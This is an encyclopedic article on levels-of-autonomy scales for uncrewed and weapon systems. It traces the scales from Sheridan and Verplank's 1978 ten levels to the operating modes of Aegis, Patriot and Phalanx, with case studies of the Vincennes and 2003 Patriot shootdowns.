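# Levels-of-autonomy frameworks for weapons and uncrewed systems

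## What a scale of autonomy grades

A level scale is an ordered list of steps that grades how a person and a machine divide a job. At the lowest step the person does all the work, at the highest the machine does, and in between they share it. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank wrote the best-known early example in 1978, a list of ten levels for undersea robots. Armed forces, standards bodies, lawyers and campaigners have since written their own for aircraft, ground robots and weapons, calling some "levels of automation" and others "levels of autonomy".

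In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Center for a New American Security, 2015), Scharre and Horowitz noted that different writers' levels of autonomy seldom match, and advised readers to give up looking for a single scale. Much of the mismatch arises because writers use similar-looking numbers to grade different things.

### The machines and the strike

An uncrewed system is a powered machine with nobody aboard that acts in the physical world to carry out assigned tasks. This definition follows the glossary in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), from the US standards institute NIST. It covers drones, robot trucks, robot submarines, stationary devices such as unattended sensors, and the operator's control unit, but not missiles, rockets or artillery. Older documents use "unmanned", and the Pentagon still does. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth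 ordered a new management post for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems" (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026).

Scharre and Horowitz define a weapon system to include the munition, the platform that launches it, the sensors, the targeting process and any communications links an attack needs. These parts may be spread across several vehicles. Weapon systems and uncrewed systems are overlapping categories. A robot that searches a collapsed building is uncrewed but is not a weapon, a Patriot battery (an American land-based missile defense system) is a weapon system with a crew, and an armed drone is both. This overlap is one reason people often apply scales written for vehicles to weapons.

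For example, an army might want to destroy a truck that carries a rocket launcher. US forces divide such an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. A drone's camera picks up a vehicle on a forest road (find). Analysts, or software, work out where it is and whether it is the launcher or a timber lorry (fix). The drone keeps it in view as it moves (track). Someone weighs whether a strike would be lawful and worthwhile, checks who lives nearby, and chooses a weapon (target). The missile is launched (engage). Afterwards, the drone films the wreck to show whether the strike worked (assess).

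The sequence "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess" (F2T2EA) began with an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that in the early twenty-first century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial slogan and later gained "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The sequence then entered doctrine, and *JP 3-60* (2018), the American joint manual on targeting, uses it for dynamic targeting, meaning strikes on targets that planners had not scheduled. Soldiers call it the "kill chain", though *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, from the military reference publisher The Lightning Press, applies it equally to nonlethal work such as airdrops.

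An army can automate each of the six steps separately, which makes them useful for studying autonomy. Software may find and track the truck while a person still decides whether to strike, or a person may spot the truck by eye before a missile homes in on it unaided.

### Supervising a machine

Supervisory control falls between steering a machine by hand and leaving it alone. A person sets goals and monitors while a computer carries out the task. NIST distinguishes an operator, who drives the robot or helps it out of trouble, from a supervisor, who gives one or more robots a mission, watches their progress, and can assign an operator to any robot that needs help. In the truck example, an operator would fly the drone with a joystick, while a supervisor would send three drones to search the forest and wait for them to report a vehicle.

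Writers on weapons usually describe the same relationship in terms of a loop. With a human "in the loop", the machine does part of the job and then waits for a person to act; with a human "on the loop", it continues unless a person stops it; with a human "out of the loop", no person can intervene. These definitions roughly follow CNAS (2015), and they have spread well beyond think tanks. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and the new text anticipates a move from "human in the loop" systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. In the same report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine is about the future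 and the official described present practice, but how much the official's statement covers depends on which decisions count as critical.

A person on the loop has less control than the term suggests. Patriot and the US Navy's ship-based Aegis defense system both have wartime modes in which they fire at incoming threats that meet set criteria, with no further action from the crew. The crew can shut the system down, but as Scharre pointed out in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, they may not learn that it is malfunctioning until it has fired at the wrong thing.

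The term "fully autonomous" also has more than one meaning. NIST uses it for a machine that adapts to conditions and completes its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention, while Scharre and Horowitz use it for a machine with which humans are *unable* to intervene. A sentry robot that finishes its patrol alone, while a guard with a stop button watches and never presses it, is fully autonomous in the NIST sense but only supervised in the other. Anyone who compares the top steps of two scales should check which meaning each one uses.

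### Four things under one number

Scharre and Horowitz divide autonomy into three dimensions: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision being automated. NIST uses three axes: human independence, mission complexity, and environmental complexity. Only the human's role appears in both schemes. Together, the two lists give four things a scale may grade: the human's role, the machine's complexity, the type of decision, and the difficulty of the mission and environment.

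The loop terms describe who decides, which depends on how a weapon is used as well as on its hardware. Scharre gives the example of the sensor fuzed weapon, an American air-launched weapon that scatters small submunitions, each with an infrared sensor that sets off a charge above a hot vehicle. A pilot who sees a column of tanks and releases the weapon over it has chosen the target. If the pilot released the same weapon blind, over an area that might or might not contain tanks, the weapon would select its own targets and so have a different place on the scale.

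A scale can grade how capable the machine is. People commonly use "automatic" for devices with simple mechanical responses, such as toasters and trip wires, "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules, and "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that their behavior can't be determined directly from their code. CNAS acknowledges that no clear boundaries separate these categories. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz gave self-driving cars as an example of "automated" systems, but such cars now rely heavily on trained neural networks, and many people would call them autonomous.

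**A scale can grade how hard the mission and the surroundings are.** Following the truck through a crowded market in the rain is harder than following it down an empty desert road, even with the same drone, software and person watching. NIST counts weather, terrain, vegetation and buildings as part of the environment, along with whether it is static or changing, friendly or hostile. Engineers measure a machine's capability by giving it harder jobs in worse places, but difficulty and capability are different, since a person may do most of the work on a hard mission and a capable machine may be used only for easy ones.

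**Which function people hand over.** A land mine and a toaster both run on very simple switches with no human in the loop once they are set, but they do different jobs. Scharre and Horowitz say it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. Within the use of force alone, they list acquiring, tracking, identifying and cueing targets, aiming, selecting and prioritizing targets, timing the shot, homing in and detonating, and they say these do not all matter equally. Scharre would focus on selecting and engaging specific targets. He discloses that he helped shape the Pentagon's policy, which also singles out that function, so his agreement is not independent support. But the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross had also singled it out, and had no such stake in the Pentagon's wording.

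A cruise missile and a land mine show how far the four can pull apart.

| What the scale grades | Cruise missile | Land mine | Higher on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the target | A person, before launch | Nobody; whoever steps on it sets it off | Mine |
| How capable the machine is | Guides itself through a long flight | Simple mechanical trigger | Missile |
| How hard the mission and surroundings are | Distance, terrain, enemy defenses | Waits in one place | Missile |
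| Which function: moving to the target | Machine | Does not arise | Missile |
| Which function: selecting the target | Person | Machine | Mine |

Whether a missile or a mine is more autonomous depends on what the scale is for. An engineer who builds guidance systems will correctly say the missile, and a lawyer who wants to know whether a human chose the particular victim will correctly say the mine.

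Even the mine's high ranking under "who decides" needs qualifying. Scharre reports that discussions of autonomous weapons generally leave mines out, and he agrees with this because a mine is so simple that its behavior is predictable, and the person who laid it knows where it is. On this view, low capability and a fixed position make up for some of the missing human decision. That reasoning applies better to a military engineer with a map of the minefield than to a farmer who walks across it ten years later. Still, it explains why two people can agree on every fact about a weapon and disagree about its level.

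### What people want from the numbers

People use autonomy scales for at least four purposes. The most modest is to provide a shared vocabulary for design. NIST began its project in 2003 because several US agencies were each describing levels of autonomy in their own way. It wanted common terms to reduce confusion, starting with Future Combat Systems, an Army program with the largest planned collection of robots in the Defense Department. Sorting weapons into categories also lets planners, lawmakers and human rights groups treat the types differently, according to Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*.

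Planners also use a scale as a development plan, with current machines on the lower levels and future ones on the higher levels. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, argues that level scales mislead, partly because using them this way draws attention to machines and away from the people who work with them. Testers want a score for how autonomous a given robot has proved to be, and NIST's working group set out to supply metrics as well as terminology.

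Lawyers and officials want a clear threshold for autonomy in weapons. US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on the subject, neither bans nor approves any particular kind of system, as Lawfare explains, but it requires an extra review before anyone may develop a weapon with a certain elevated degree of autonomy. How that degree is defined therefore matters. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still described a lack of agreement on what the term means.

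A level of autonomy is an ordinal number, which gives only a position in an order, like a finishing place in a race. NIST defines "level" in this way, as a relative position or rank on a scale. A drone at level 6 ranks above a drone at level 3, but that does not make it twice as autonomous, and the difference between levels 3 and 4 may be trivial while the difference between levels 4 and 5 is enormous.

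Autonomy levels are ranked, but the steps between them may not be equal. This doesn't matter for a vocabulary, which needs only distinct names, or for a legal line, which needs only the order and one well-placed boundary. It does matter for a development plan. If a service promises level 3 in five years and level 6 in ten, the schedule looks even, but the scale gives no reason to expect that moving from level 3 to level 6 will be as easy as reaching level 3.

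A scale that only ranks its steps causes the most trouble when testers add or average scores, as they tend to do. Suppose testers grade two drones on navigation and target selection, using a four-step scale. Drone A gets 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. Drone B gets 3 and 3, an average of 3, and seems more autonomous. Now relabel the top step 10 instead of 4. The steps are still in the same order, so the new scale carries the same information. But drone A now averages 5.5 and seems more autonomous than drone B, although neither drone has changed. Under a rule such as "no function above step 3", drone B passes and drone A fails, whatever number the top step has.

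## The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank, 1978

The ten levels that later writers applied to drones and missiles first appeared as a table in Sheridan and Verplank's 188-page report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). A teleoperator is a machine with its own sensors and motors that a person operates from a distance. The report reviewed how people use underwater vehicles and their arms in this way to search, recover objects and manipulate equipment. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). At the time, the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory, was developing an arm for a cable-free submersible and planned for a person to supervise the arm through a computer.

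### Control through murk and delay

An undersea vehicle is much harder to control without a cable. Radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, so a free-swimming vehicle usually communicates by sound, which travels at about 1,500 meters a second. If the vehicle is 3,000 meters down, its picture reaches the ship two seconds late, and the operator's correction takes another two seconds to arrive. A vehicle drifting at half a meter a second moves two meters in those four seconds, enough to miss whatever it was reaching for. Sound also carries little data, so the operator gets a slow series of still frames or a sonar image, and in muddy water the frames may show almost nothing.

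Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposed laying a "predictor" over the latest picture to help the operator steer despite the slow images. In his simulations, the predictor allowed good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible. But the operator still had to control every movement. The alternative was to give the vehicle short tasks it could complete on its own, but in the 1970s untethered vehicles could only follow simple preprogrammed routes or steer toward a target.

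Sheridan and Verplank suggested supervisory control rather than a fully autonomous robot. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) quotes their 1978 text as saying that neither the devices nor the understanding needed to build such a robot existed. They suggested levels of automation as a way to gain some of its benefits without building one. They also expected better computers to increase "the need for improved man-computer interaction", because machines would take over some human jobs and place more emphasis on the others.

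Engineers at the time tended to assign each task entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts had published a list of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", which encouraged designers to assign tasks this way. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a cruder rule, under which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the person. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

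### The ten levels

The table below paraphrases Sheridan's short 1992 version of the scale, which Inagaki reprints. It breaks down each level by the questions whose answers change from one level to the next.

| Level | Who finds the options | Who chooses | The person's part before the action | What the person hears afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Does everything | Nothing to report |
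| 2 | Computer lists them all | Person | Chooses and acts | Nothing to report |
| 3 | Computer, which cuts the list to a few | Person | Chooses from the short list and acts | Nothing to report |
| 4 | Computer | Person, after the computer recommends one | Takes or ignores the advice, and acts | Nothing to report |
| 5 | Computer | Computer | Must approve, or nothing happens | Not specified |
| 6 | Computer | Computer | May veto within a limited time | Not specified |
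| 7 | Computer | Computer | None | Always a report |
| 8 | Computer | Computer | None | A report if the person asks |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | None | A report if the computer decides to give one |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | None; the computer ignores the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the computer only advises. Inagaki puts the collision-avoidance system in airliners at level 4 because it can tell pilots to climb but cannot move the aircraft. Pilots are supposed to start the maneuver within five seconds, though they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. The scale does not measure the pressure on the person, so a level 5 machine that can wait hours for approval ranks above a level 4 system that calls for action within five seconds.

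At level 5 the computer carries out the action only if a person approves it, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it. Weapons writers call these "in the loop" and "on the loop" respectively. Levels 7 to 10 look like "out of the loop", but a person who learns at level 7 that the machine has made a mistake may still be able to switch it off before it makes another. Johnson and colleagues point out that the 1978 table had no "stop" function, even though a person at level 6 needs one.

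Levels 9 and 10 are hard to tell apart in the short version, because a level 9 computer that never decides to report looks the same to the operator as a level 10 computer.

### Recovering an instrument from the seabed

Suppose the crew of a research ship wants to recover a current meter, an instrument that recorded the flow of water for a year and now lies on its side in the silt, 3,000 meters down. A vehicle hovers over it, and its arm could grip the lifting ring, the metal frame or the housing, though the housing might crack.

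Suppose an operator must send a mechanical arm to a ring, a frame or a housing. At level 1 the operator studies the pictures, chooses the ring and sends the command. At level 2 the computer marks all three places on the picture, and at level 3 it marks only the ring and the frame. At level 4 it recommends the ring, but the operator may notice that the ring has corroded and send the arm to the frame instead.

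At level 5 the computer proposes the ring and holds the arm still until the operator agrees. At level 6 it announces that it will grip the ring in thirty seconds, and does so unless the operator objects. If the sound link fails for a minute, the level 5 arm waits and the ship loses a minute. The level 6 arm grips the ring even if it is corroded, because the operator can't send a veto. Even with a working link, the operator has only twenty-six seconds to object, since the announcement takes two seconds to reach the ship and the veto takes two to reach the arm.

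At level 7 the arm grips the ring without asking and always sends a report. At level 8 it sends a report only when the operator asks, and at level 9 the computer sends one only in certain cases, such as when its force sensor registers a slip. The arm does the same thing with the same skill at all three levels, so moving it from level 7 to level 9 only reduces its reporting.

At level 10 the computer decides whether to grip the ring, and the operator has no say. That level applies only to this one grip. Sheridan and Verplank headed their table as a list of levels "for a single elemental decisive step", and a recovery contains many such steps. If the steps have different levels, the recovery as a whole has no level. The crew might let the vehicle search at level 7, insist on level 5 when it identifies the object, since old ammunition also lies on the seabed, accept level 6 for the grip, and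 bring the load up by hand at level 1.

### From three pages to ten lines

The 1978 table filled three pages. According to Johnson and colleagues, it had columns for the description of each level, what the human does and what the computer does, with arrows showing which action triggered which. Sheridan and Verplank built the levels from a small set of functions: request options, get options, select an action, approve it, start it, and tell the human about it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, likewise describe the ten levels as made by assigning such functions to the human or the computer. A footnote allowed for other variations, so the ten levels were not a complete set.

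Most later readers know the scale as a list of ten single lines. Sheridan's 1992 version already had that form, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, printed a very similar list alongside a new model that gave separate levels to four stages of a task. Every line in the 2000 list, as Johnson and colleagues reprint it, begins with "The computer". The list no longer has the original's human column, arrows or limit to a single step.

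The wording of level 6 also changed, from a computer that "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it" in 1978 to one that "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" in 2000. Both describe a veto, but the older wording requires designers to give the human enough time to use it, while the newer one sets only a time limit. Three seconds would meet the 2000 wording but hardly meet the 1978 one for an operator who must first work out what a blurred picture shows. Anyone who cites level 6 as proof that a person can intervene should check which wording the designers followed.

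At level 1, the short version has the human "do it all". PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, prints a "revised" list in which the human does the whole task except for the machine's actual operation. A wiki is weak evidence of the 1978 wording, but this version suits a teleoperator better because nobody on the ship could reach the current meter without a mechanical arm.

The condensed lists also changed how the levels relate to one another. In Sheridan's 1992 version, levels 2 to 9 form one sentence, in which "and" marks a step that builds on the line above and "or" marks one that replaces it. Level 5 adds execution to the suggestion at level 4, and level 6 replaces the approval at level 5 with a veto. Johnson and colleagues print the 2000 list with level 10 at the top and the labels "high" and "low" at the ends, which they say authors often add. In that order, the levels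 no longer read as a sentence and look like a ladder instead.

Later writers often mix the versions. For example, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues credit the phrase about a computer that "decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human" to the 1978 report, although it matches the later short list. They argue that most systems belong somewhere between the two extremes, which is the point Sheridan and Verplank wanted to make.

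### What the authors wanted the list to do

The evidence suggests that the levels had a modest purpose. The table's heading limits it to one decision, and the levels take up three pages of a report that also covers vehicles, hardware, programming languages and theories of operator performance. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". In his later book, he responded to the complaint that the list did not tell designers how to use it, writing that such guidance "was never intended in the original paper".

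That last remark is a recollection from long afterwards, and an author has an obvious interest in answering critics this way, but it fits the table. The list shows a designer that there are choices between full manual control and full automation, but it gives no reason to prefer level 5 to level 6 for the current meter. That choice depends on how often the sound link fails, how fragile the instrument is and how well the computer recognizes a lifting ring. Johnson and colleagues complain that the levels leave designers to build something, try it and then build something else. This describes the list accurately, and it is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the list as a design method.

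### Deciding, acting and informing on one line

The list ranks several different things on a single scale. From level 1 to level 4, the computer gradually takes over thinking about the options. From 4 to 7, it takes over the action, and the person goes from having to approve it, to being able to stop it, to having no say. From 7 to 9, only the reporting changes. Johnson and colleagues object that the scheme mixes reasoning, decisions and actions, and mixes the task itself with the teamwork around it, such as asking, approving and reporting.

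The ten levels do not separate every combination of human control and reporting. Once the computer chooses the action, the designer can require approval, allow a veto or do neither, and can make the computer report always, on request or at its own discretion, which makes nine arrangements. Levels 7, 8 and 9 cover the three with neither approval nor veto, while levels 5 and 6 must cover the other six. Johnson and colleagues combined the veto of level 6 with the reporting rule of level 8 as an illustration, and noted that the original footnote permitted this.

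There is no obvious way to rank all nine. An operator who gets thirty seconds to veto each grip but never hears the result has a level 6 machine. An operator who cannot veto a grip but gets a prompt report after each one has a level 7 machine, which the scale ranks as giving less control. That ranking is right if the job is to recover one fragile instrument, because a report after the grip comes too late to prevent a cracked housing. If the job is to collect two hundred identical rocks, the second operator may well have more control, because they can halt the remaining grips after the first report of trouble.

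Even the lower levels may be out of order. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when a computer filters the options and the person has no other way of learning what they were. At level 3, the computer might drop the frame from the list because its software rates the ring as easier to hold. The operator then chooses freely between the ring and the housing but never considers the frame, which was the best choice. An operator can more easily disagree with a level 4 computer that recommends the ring but shows the whole picture.

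Kaber and Endsley describe a ten-level list that assigns four functions separately: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Monitoring is a useful addition, because somebody has to notice the current meter before anyone can decide how to lift it, and the 1978 functions begin with a request for options. Assigning the functions separately also makes the ranking problem visible. Between levels 6 and 7, the computer takes over generating options entirely, but selection, which the human and computer had shared, goes back to the human alone, so whether level 7 is a step up depends on which function matters more.

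The list also fits poorly when human and computer work at once, because it describes them taking turns. Sheridan and Verplank discussed this elsewhere in the same report, according to de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. Human and computer "share" control when they work on the same task at the same time, and "trade" it when they take turns. If the computer holds the vehicle steady against the current while the operator moves the arm, the two are sharing the recovery, and no single level describes them. Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can score high on both. The steadied vehicle is a good example, because the computer does more and this lets the operator place the gripper more precisely.

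### Nothing about difficulty

Smart Information Flow Technologies, an engineering firm, describes the scale as a measure of authority that shows how human and automation relate to each other but "doesn't say much about specifically what ...". A simple machine can therefore rate higher than a more capable one, as a land mine rates higher than a cruise missile for decision authority. A gripper that closes whenever something touches its palm is at level 10 for that step, while a vehicle that finds the current meter and plans its own approach is at level 5 if it needs human approval before it grips.

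Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough, and they say autonomy depends on the situation as well as the task. In clear, still water, the operator can use the twenty-six seconds at level 6 to look at the ring, see the corrosion and stop the arm. When the vehicle's thrusters have stirred up the silt, the picture is gray and the veto is close to a guess, even though the level is still 6.

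## Operating modes of air and missile defense systems, 1980s to today

A few seconds may decide whether a missile hits a warship, so a computer that waits for the crew's approval can be more dangerous than one that does not. In the 1980s the US Army and Navy introduced air defense weapons whose crews can choose whether the computer waits. Each setting, called an operating mode, determines which steps the weapon performs without the crew's approval. The modes have names instead of numbers, but they divide work between person and machine much as Sheridan and Verplank's levels do.

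### Seconds to respond

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records how long one shot took. After the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes turned his firing key, 17 seconds passed before two missiles left the ship and another 21 before they hit. An antiship missile skimming the waves at 300 meters a second would arrive 83 seconds after coming over the horizon 25 kilometers away. If the intercept took the same 38 seconds, the crew would have at most 45 to notice the missile, identify it and decide. A missile three times as fast would arrive in 28 seconds. The 1988 intercept happened eight nautical miles out, and a closer one would be quicker, but the crew would still have little time to decide.

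Crews on land can have even less time. In 2003 a Patriot crew had under ten seconds to decide about an aircraft that the system had labeled a missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. CNAS counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have human-supervised autonomous modes for attacks that come too quickly for a person to respond.

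Automatic fire can hit airliners or friendly aircraft in the same airspace. With selectable modes on the same weapon, a crew may choose to let the computer fire by itself at a salvo of ballistic missiles but approve every shot under a busy air route.

### The modes of Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

Many US Navy ships use Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles, to defend themselves and the ships around them. The Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets at once. Patriot is the Army's land-based counterpart. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles in the last few seconds before they reach a ship. Its land version, C-RAM, protects bases from rockets, artillery and mortar shells.

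The table below gives each system's modes and the closest level on the 1978 scale. The Aegis modes come from Brookings' *In the Loop*, the two Patriot modes from Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), and the Phalanx and C-RAM entry from The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017).

| System and mode | What the machine does alone | What the crew does | Closest 1978 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, semi-automatic | Tracks targets and helps to judge them | Judges with the system when and at what to shoot | 4 or 5 |
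| Aegis, automatic special | Decides how to attack, following the crew's priorities | Sets the priorities, such as bombers before fighters | 6 or 7 |
| Aegis, automatic | Fights without the crew and sends them data | Nothing is required | 6 or 7 |
| Aegis, casualty | Does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit | Nothing is required | 7 or above |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Detects, tracks and classifies | Must authorize the shot, or nothing happens | 5 |
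| Patriot, automatic | Also fires | May halt the engagement | 6 |
| Phalanx and C-RAM, switched on | Selects targets and fires | May press "Abort" or switch the gun off | 6 |

The Aegis matches are approximate because Brookings describes each mode in a single line and doesn't say whether the crew can veto a particular shot, which is the difference between levels 6 and 7. A Navy specification for ships' combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, gives a different list of modes (manual, semiautomatic and automatic). It requires the manuals to cover these modes for missions against aircraft, submarines and surface ships and for shore bombardment.

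The Patriot modes fit the scale better because they differ in whether the crew must approve an engagement or can veto it. In both modes the crew can also abort a missile in flight, the kind of "stop" function that the 1978 table lacked. Hawley complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement while it runs.

He traces this to the mode's origin. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the company had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once its crew gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer fought most of the battle alone. This suited a nuclear war, in which commanders would tolerate enormous risks and few friendly aircraft would be near the target. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where it is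 much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode, which designers had included partly because it already existed.

According to The Strategist, Patriot by design requires a human to press a "Confirm" button, which would make it "one-third autonomous". Patriot requires this only in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, its crew has about the same role as the crew of Phalanx, which the same article rates two-thirds autonomous. The article's fractions therefore describe a weapon in a particular setting, and Patriot's fraction changes when its mode is switched.

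### Rules set in advance

An automatic mode usually limits which targets the computer can shoot at. Operators on an Aegis ship enter doctrine statements, which are conditions that a target must meet before the computer takes a given action. For example, a statement might have the computer fire at any object that approaches from the north below 100 meters, flies faster than 250 meters a second and sends no friendly identification signal. Under that statement, the computer would not fire at an airliner at 10,000 meters, even in automatic mode, because the airliner is too high. The Navy specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to crews inserting doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and surroundings.

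Two ships in the same mode can therefore behave very differently. If one crew's statement covers only low, fast objects from one direction and another's covers anything unidentified within 20 miles, both ships are at level 6, but the second crew has delegated far more to the system. The 1978 levels describe whether a person acts at the moment of decision, but not how much people decided beforehand.

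Presets can also control jammers and decoys as well as guns and missiles. The Navy fire controlman training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes a Ship Self-Defense System that combines data from several sensors and ranks the threats. The system displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the incoming missile, launches decoys or combines these responses.

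An air defense system can operate under different rules for different threats at the same time. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as the Defense Science Board (2005) explained, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. The computer's classification of an object determined which of these three rules applied. If the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile, the battery might fire by itself at a target it was not supposed to shoot.

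The scale can describe each of these arrangements, but no single number on it describes the whole battery. In its 2012 report, the Defense Science Board recommended that designers allow the division of work between human and computer to vary by mission phase and level of command. Any treaty limiting the modes would also be hard to verify, because changing modes with a switch inside a control van leaves little for an outside inspector to see.

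### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the Airbus, killing all 290 people aboard.

Captain Will Rogers authorized this launch. He had asked his superiors for permission to fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles and did not respond to warnings, and they had agreed. He held fire when it came within that range and turned the key when it was about nine miles away. On the 1978 scale this engagement was at level 5 or below, meaning the computer did not fire without human approval.

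The Aegis computer also had the right data. Investigators reconstructed the flight from the ship's tapes and found that the airliner had climbed steadily inside its air corridor while sending a civilian identification signal. Data from another ship, USS Sides, supported this. But the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving toward them.

The mistake began with identification. Warships send out a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code in one of several "modes" (unrelated to a weapon system's operating modes). Shortly after the airliner took off, an operator on the Vincennes picked up a military code that intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators suspected that the code came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had set his equipment to query the area around the airport and had to move that setting by hand to follow the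 airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline schedule in a dark room and did not find the flight, which was late and crossed time zones between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

Less than half a minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air warfare adviser had the same figures in front of him but passed on the report without checking them. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. The crew also mistook the airliner's speed for a fighter's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Medical experts suggested that men who expected an attack had unconsciously rejected data that did not fit. The captain's large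 screens could not show altitude in real time.

Reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, was heading straight for the ship during a gunfight, and had not answered warnings. Both defended Rogers's decision, and the chairman put the main responsibility on Iran. The reviewers were American officers judging an American ship, and they had neither the flight recorder nor the wreckage. Their account of the altitude is still hard to doubt, because it rests on recorded data and contradicts the crew's memory.

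The radar worked and the human approval step functioned as designed, but identification, reporting and display design failed. The chairman said nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. He recommended more "human engineering" on the displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest.

Whether the computer would have done better alone depends on the preset rule. A rule that covered only descending aircraft would have spared Flight 655, because the computer had the correct altitude. Under a rule based on identity, the computer might well have destroyed the airliner, because the crew had entered it into the system as an F-14 and standing orders already classed every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

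### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot crews first used their automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles. The semi-automatic mode was a poor fit because ballistic missiles come in too fast for an operator to work through each step. Anecdotal reports described near misses on friendly aircraft, but the Army was proud of the system after the war. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who ran Patriot's development and training.

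In 2003 Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* places the shootdowns in March and April 2003, though some papers date them to 2004, perhaps because investigations continued into that year. The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one.

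In the Tornado case, the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, so the self-defense rule permitted a shot. The evidence about the system's operating mode is indirect. Hawley writes that commanders afterwards put their launchers on standby so that the system could "remain" in automatic, which implies that automatic was the usual setting. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic". A window of under ten seconds would have left little practical difference between approving the shot and failing to veto it.

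The mode is clearer for the F/A-18. Commanders had ordered launchers kept on standby because they wanted a second look before any launch, and this order led directly to the shootdown. The batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready status. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18.

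In theory, the standby order had turned a level 6 weapon into something like level 5, since a person had to act before it could fire. But the same act both readied the weapon and approved firing, and the officer who performed it thought he was only readying the weapon.

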